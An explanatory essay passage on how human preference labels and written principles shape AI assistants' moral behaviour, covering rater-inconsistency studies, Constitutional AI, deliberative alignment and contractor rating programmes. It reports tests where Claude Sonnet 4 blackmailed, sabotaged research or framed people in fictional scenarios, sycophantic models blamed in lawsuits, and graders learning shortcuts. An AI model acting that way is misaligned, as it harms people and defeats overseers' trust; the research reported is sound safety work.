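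The researchers also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the assistant eventually changed the subject by asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college education objected when an assistant suggested tea for a cough, but those with less education considered it safe. A majority vote removes many such differences. For most of the groups, the method found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe, and it found more of these disagreements for minority groups.

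This is the best evidence here that labels contain raters' own views, but the method has limits. Its rules can count features only as signs of danger, so they can't represent a rater who thinks a clear warning makes a risky answer acceptable. Different rules can also fit the same labels, and Oesterling and colleagues found that some apparent differences between groups were two ways of describing cases on which both agreed. A rater who dislikes changes of subject may have a firm moral view that clearer instructions might not change. To find out, the company would have to clarify the rule and ask again.

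The researchers did something close to this with GPT-4o. They told it to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another, and their method correctly identified the difference. This shows that the method can detect a change of policy when the labels reflect it, but people may not follow a policy as reliably as GPT-4o did.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had judged nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, they found 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them, about 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

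In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help. One rater saw it three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude, because the rater probably had no real preference to report. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers call this a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the same answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

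The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be mistakes in doing the task and 1 to be a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, asks people to rate how harmful a prompt is. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, people's scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues also report an inconsistency rate of 35.7% across all seven pairs they studied, but they considered the prompts in four of those pairs unequally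 harmful, so some of the differences were reasonable.

Inconsistent ratings matter more when their errors don't cancel out, as in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Part of the 18.6% may have nothing to do with inconsistency, because removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. The scale could also create a link between consistency and strictness. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 has much less room to contradict themselves by 15 points than someone who uses the middle of the scale. If this explains much of the pattern, a company that removed "inconsistent" raters to improve data quality would in effect be removing its lenient raters and changing its moral standard. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is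 still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

Scores may also be less stable than comparisons. A rater whose score for the firm demand drops from 87 to 54 might still prefer it to the refusal both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that a weak preference can be worth learning. If someone chooses C over B on three days out of four, that is useful information unless the change comes from something irrelevant, such as which response appeared first.

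The researchers report that the inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. They also report that raters' background, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation, so a company probably couldn't solve the problem by hiring a different kind of person.

### Why one label can't serve two standards

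The audits suggest that finished labels mix a shared dislike of obvious harm with personal views, misread instructions and guesses. Coyne argues that companies make this worse when they use one label for incompatible purposes.

Suppose a company wants raters to apply its policy and also to report what is harmful. A rater can do both when the two standards agree. But if the policy permits the firm demand and the rater believes it would do serious harm, the rater has to drop one standard, and nobody can tell from the label which one.

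Coyne allows an exception when the company's standard defers to the community's. If the policy is to treat something as offensive whenever the community does, a rater who reports the community's view is also applying the policy. The company should then choose raters who know the community well, even if they often disagree with its staff. The exception doesn't apply to a company that claims to give raters authority while training them to copy its judgments.

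Coyne describes three ways in which a confused pipeline can fail:

- **Self-defeat:** one part of the process works against another. A company might recruit people with varied experience to find more kinds of harm, then average away their differences. Coyne's real examples are milder: OpenAI's screening question about cultural groups and Anthropic's daily guidance to its raters.
- **Fragmentation:** unclear instructions leave each rater to choose a standard. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs.
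- **Misattribution:** a company's public account of its labels doesn't match how it produced them. Coyne's main worry here is the company that advertises its raters' independence after steering them.

Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree. The DICES raters who objected to changes of subject fit this explanation, since the instructions allowed their interpretation. But fragmentation can't explain much of what Ghafouri and colleagues found, such as a rater scoring the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Clearer guidance on whose values to apply wouldn't address that inconsistency.

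People can also misattribute labels after a company has published its data. Anthropic's 2022 paper described both the raters' freedom and the researchers' guidance. Someone who later calls the labels "human preferences" leaves out the guidance, the question about harm and the small group of people who did most of the work.

### Separate questions for separate purposes

Coyne's remedy is to divide the work into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks:

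| Question | Whose judgment should decide |
|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | The company's, perhaps informed by what customers like |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The community's, which raters report |
| Is this medication dose correct? | That of people with relevant knowledge |
| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | The public's, through representative raters |

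The election example is the least convincing. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks a refusal raises issues of democratic legitimacy. A panel could then vote to withhold a true answer, and people who rely on the assistant for facts would have good reason to object.

For the flatmate request, a company could apply its own rule against blackmail, ask people with legal knowledge whether C describes the small claims process correctly, and ask a sample of users whether B's lecture is insulting. If one answer later proved wrong, the company could correct it without discarding the others. Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, which also supports separating the questions.

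But the company would still have to combine the answers. Choosing between B and C largely means weighing the flatmate's possible distress against the user's need for help, and asking separate questions only postpones that decision. Coyne replies that a single score already contains such a weighting, and that a company can ask whether its own judgment, evidence or public authority should set it. Separating the questions makes the decision more visible, but it remains just as hard. Separate pipelines also cost more, and Coyne accepts that at some point the extra cost would outweigh the benefit.

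### What public labels can show about private ones

The audits are direct evidence about many open models. Buyl and colleagues count more than 240 models trained on Anthropic's public dataset. The audits are indirect evidence about the leading companies' current assistants, because those companies keep their recent labels private.

Some of the problems probably carry over to private data, since any rater choosing between B and C must weigh one value against another. Other problems may be smaller there, because long manuals and regular training could make labels follow company policy more closely than Anthropic's labels did in 2022. But private raters may also face harder tasks under more time pressure, which could lead to more guessing.

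Labels are also only one influence on what an assistant does. Buyl and colleagues compared how raters and models ranked the 21 principles, using a scale on which 0% means the same order and 100% the reverse. On Anthropic's data, the reward models they trained were 14% and 21% away from the raters, but the assistants trained with those reward models were 44% and 71% away. The raters' priorities may be partly lost between the reward model and the assistant. This is weak evidence, because the researchers asked small models which response was better instead of examining responses the models wrote. One of those models went against a clear consensus about two-thirds of the time, more often than if it had chosen at random, so it may not have handled the question properly.

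Companies could find out much more about their own labels. They may already have rater identifiers, gold labels and the dates of past guideline changes. Before a change takes effect, a company could have raters judge a few hundred affected pairs twice under the old rule, then once under the new one. It could then estimate how many answers followed the policy, how many followed raters' own views and how many were guesses, and publish those estimates without releasing the manual.

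## How much human comparison still shapes assistants

A company can teach an assistant moral behaviour without human labels, so knowing what the labels contain does not establish how much they matter. Raters' harmlessness comparisons were probably the main source of that behaviour in the assistant Anthropic described in early 2022. By that December, the company had trained another assistant without any harmlessness comparisons from raters. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published methods that rely on written documents for much of this teaching, although both still pay large numbers of people to judge responses.

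### A model judges harm

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers started with an assistant that had learned only to be helpful and would probably have written the threat to the flatmate. In the first stage, they had it correct itself:

1. The assistant answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335.
2. The researchers asked the assistant to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, for example by pointing out anything unethical or illegal.
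3. The assistant rewrote the answer to remove those faults. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting until they had four revisions.
4. They trained a pretrained model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them using a principle from another list of 16. One such principle favoured what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers used the probability the feedback model gave each response as the label. If it gave 0.7 to C, the firm demand, and 0.3 to B, the refusal with a lecture, the Bradley-Terry formula would put C's score about 0.85 above B's. These graded labels worked much better than simple wins and losses.

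The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1 for nearly every answer, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They fixed this by keeping the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so no label could imply a score difference of more than about 0.4.

The feedback model produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers combined these with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people, trained a reward model on both sets, then ran reinforcement learning as before. People therefore supplied about 43% of the comparisons, but none of the harmlessness comparisons.

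Human testers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on raters' harmlessness comparisons, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The test was not quite fair to the raters, because Anthropic had asked them only about harm but told the testers to consider evasiveness too. The result shows that a model with good instructions can produce better training data than people who were asked a poor question, but not that it would have beaten people who had the same instructions.

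### An assistant learns the policy

The assistant in *Constitutional AI* learned from revisions and scores based on the principles, but never from the text of the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the wording of a harm policy. OpenAI used it for its o-series, which were early reasoning models, meaning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The method has five steps:

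1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model a request together with the part of the harm policy that covers such requests. The model reasons about the policy and writes an answer.
3. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers. To reproduce the reasoning, the model has to learn what the policy contains.
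5. In reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the policy.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that in the last step the second model sees only the request and the final answer, not the reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple code to ask how to pay for a porn site without the police tracing them. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids help with breaking the law, and refuses. A model like this could recognise the blackmail in the flatmate request in the same way. Whether it then offered the firm demand would depend mainly on how the policy treats lawful alternatives.

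OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones that looked risky. This result is useful because safety training often improves one at the expense of the other. But o1 was also much better at reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

The method required no human-written answers or reasoning. OpenAI's staff still wrote the policy, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whether raters' comparisons helped train the helpful model in the first step.

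### Claude learns the reasons

Anthropic's constitution also changed between 2022 and 2026, from a list of short instructions for a feedback model to a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues describe three ways Anthropic uses or supports it in training. Claude learns from documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then from conversations that demonstrate good answers to difficult questions, and finally from reinforcement learning in varied situations.

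To produce the conversations, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user faces a moral problem. Claude drafted the user's message, improved it, and wrote an answer under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

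The researchers tested this data on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional situations in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared it with training on situations much like the tests. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples like the tests, in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
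| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users with moral problems (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone therefore worked poorly, even when the examples closely resembled the test. Conversations that explained the reasons worked much better, even though the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma in the advice data. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

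Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF to select the good examples. This worked even less well than the selection that produced the 15% figure. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. Anything it had learned about chat from Anthropic's preference data did not carry over to situations where an AI can take actions.

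This is fairly good evidence that written reasons can change moral behaviour without new harmlessness comparisons from people. But most of the experiments used older or smaller Claude models, and the main tests measured what the AI does on its own initiative, not how it answers someone who wants to threaten a flatmate. The researchers also warn that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and that developers still need a way to make the rewards used in that training consistent with the constitution.

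### What people still do

Human feedback is still a large operation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, summarises a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its human feedback platforms had lacked these filters. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to models through the unfiltered platforms. They generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

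An exchange is not necessarily a comparison, and Constantin's article doesn't show how many exchanges concerned moral questions. Some certainly involved harm, since Anthropic flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk when it searched them for dangerous biological content. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the others came from red teaming. So people still try to provoke harmful responses, but it isn't clear whether they also choose the less harmful of two responses.

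The most detailed recent account of raters' work is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which concerns OpenAI and describes internal documents seen by the news site 404 Media. Hundreds of contractors judge responses to real ChatGPT prompts. For each task, the rater reads the prompt, which may include a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses.

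One guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that raters look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). ChatGPT may say it found information, but it must not talk as if it were a chef or claim to know how the user feels.

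Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. They send tasks with possible safety concerns or personal information to someone else, and the project is separate from OpenAI's teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. A rater who received the flatmate request would therefore probably escalate it, and might never compare the threat with the refusal and the firm demand.

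Project Lily is still relevant to moral behaviour. Suppose the user only wants ChatGPT to agree that the flatmate deserves to lose her job. A rater who marks down an agreeable answer as sycophantic helps decide whether the assistant encourages revenge. If the user asks for a polite reminder and gets a lecture about debt and friendship, the rater can mark that down as condescending. Neither choice is a harmlessness comparison, but both affect how the assistant treats people. Choices that seem to be only about style can have serious consequences. Cox notes that several lawsuits partly blame an overly sycophantic ChatGPT model for users' suicides.

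One reviewer told 404 Media that the instructions constantly changed and often conflicted. If so, some of the labels probably reflect standards that raters had to choose for themselves, as labels in the public datasets do.

Anthropic also uses human review for users who have switched the setting on, according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). It also pays for comparisons that have little to do with morality. IT之家's *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, describes about 1,000 software engineers who compare code from two models and choose the version they prefer. They earn $280 for a task that takes about an hour. In 2025, a freelancer told Nieman Lab about checking whether a chatbot's cover letters used the right experience and tone, on a platform where most projects paid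 her $17 to $20 an hour.

### Specialists and automated graders

Some companies now want fewer raters without special expertise. In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people who labelled data for Grok, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The company told them it no longer needed most of its generalists and announced plans to increase its number of specialists tenfold.

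Hiring specialists could reduce the influence of ordinary people's moral judgments, because a doctor hired to check medical answers may seldom see a question about a dispute between flatmates. But xAI listed safety among the fields it was hiring in, alongside finance and medicine. The cuts show a change in the kind of person xAI wanted, but they aren't evidence that a model took over the work.

Elsewhere, models do some of the comparing, often after learning from people. Developers can train a grading model to write a critique of two responses and then pick one, rewarding it when its pick matches a person's choice. The grader can then judge far more responses than the people it learned from could, spreading their mistakes as well as their good judgment. It may also learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reason. If people prefer a firm demand to a threat, for example, a grader could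 match their choice by picking the more formal message, and then approve a threat written in formal language. Some researchers therefore now compare a grader's reasons, as well as its verdicts, with people's.

### Raters who use AI

A label a company records as human may also come from a model. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors. All three said reviewers must not use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One shared what appeared to be their own termination letter.

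The contractors who check other people's work look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Under their instructions, they can't use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or tell a suspected contractor what raised suspicion. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

These checks work better on written critiques than on comparisons, because a choice between two responses has no wording or punctuation to examine. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better has in effect supplied AI feedback, but without the written principles that Anthropic's researchers gave their feedback model. The company then doesn't know which model made the judgment or what it was told to look for. Cox's reports don't show how common this is.

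A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, and a simple calculation partly supports that view. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer the firm demand to the threat, which corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2. If one rater in ten always chose the opposite of what a careful rater would, the share would fall to 82% and the difference to about 1.5. The reward model would still score the firm demand higher. On a closer question, where careful raters split 55 to 45, the same reversed choices would shrink the majority to 54%, and a small sample could easily miss a majority that narrow.

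### Whether written principles replace raters' judgment

Written principles make the company's judgment explicit and easier to change. *Constitutional AI* reports that its assistant was too accusatory, and that its tone seemed to improve after some of the principles were rewritten to discourage this. Rule-based rewards gave OpenAI similar control over how its assistant refuses requests.

A principle that tells a model to choose the less harmful response does not define harm, so the choice still depends on what the model treats as harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, using more principles did not noticeably change how harmless the revised answers were. This may be because many of the principles were similar, but the result also suggests that the revisions depended largely on the model's general sense of harm. The harmlessness scores came from a reward model trained on raters' comparisons, so even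 this test relied on the raters' judgment.

The basic feedback model probably got its general sense of harm from the very large body of mostly human writing it had learned from. When the researchers wanted the feedback model to write out its reasoning, they used the helpful assistant instead, which had also learned from raters' helpfulness comparisons. Raters who never answered a question about harm may therefore still have influenced the harmlessness labels.

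Later work also suggests that what a model learns first matters. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude's safety training didn't cover a situation, Claude fell back on expectations from its original training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly argues that when models trained to reason about safety behave unsafely, the behaviour comes from their base models.

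Assistants trained on written principles are still influenced by the people whose writing is in the training data, but this does little to support the claim about harmlessness comparisons. A novelist whose book is in that data has not compared two responses under rater guidelines. Anyone arguing that raters matter needs to show that raters' choices, in particular, still affect moral behaviour.

The better argument for raters is that moral behaviour includes much more than refusing harmful requests. The choice between B and C depends on how far an assistant should help, whether it should comment on the user's motives and how it should speak to someone who is angry. People still judge these qualities in large numbers, under headings such as helpfulness and tone. They also test finished models, and the results can influence which version a company releases. *Constitutional AI*, for example,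 used 8,135 comparisons about harm to evaluate its assistants.

People also write the principles, but they are rarely the people who do the rating. The 2022 researchers chose theirs in what they called a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them, as Collective Constitutional AI later tried to do. Using written principles has moved decisions about serious harm away from thousands of raters and towards a few policy writers. Raters seem to have kept more influence over how an assistant behaves within the limits those writers set.

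Most of the moral shaping of Claude and ChatGPT probably no longer comes from people comparing responses for harmlessness, because the published methods give a large role to written documents and to models that apply them. Human comparisons may still account for most of it at smaller developers that train on old public datasets. There is too little public information about Grok or Gemini to tell.

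### What only the companies can know

The main uncertainty is how much of each kind of data each company uses and at what stage. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the chat conversations that dominated Claude 4's safety training were standard RLHF data. This suggests that preferences still mattered a great deal in 2025, well after *Constitutional AI*. But Anthropic had used AI feedback for years by then, and the description doesn't separate people's choices from a model's.

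To determine how much human comparison still shapes an assistant, outsiders would need to know how many comparisons came from people, how many of those raised a moral issue, and how heavily the company weighted them. They would also need to know which model supplied the AI feedback and what data it was trained on. Project Lily's critiques might train a reward model or an automated grader, or only help OpenAI compare versions of ChatGPT, and the raters' influence would be very different in each case.

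Even the exact proportions of training data from each source wouldn't show how much human comparisons shape an assistant, because a small amount of data can have a large effect, as it did in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards. A company could measure the effect directly by training one copy of its assistant without human harmlessness comparisons and another without the written principles, then giving both the flatmate request. But if either source alone is enough to teach an assistant not to write blackmail, both copies will refuse, and each source will look unnecessary.
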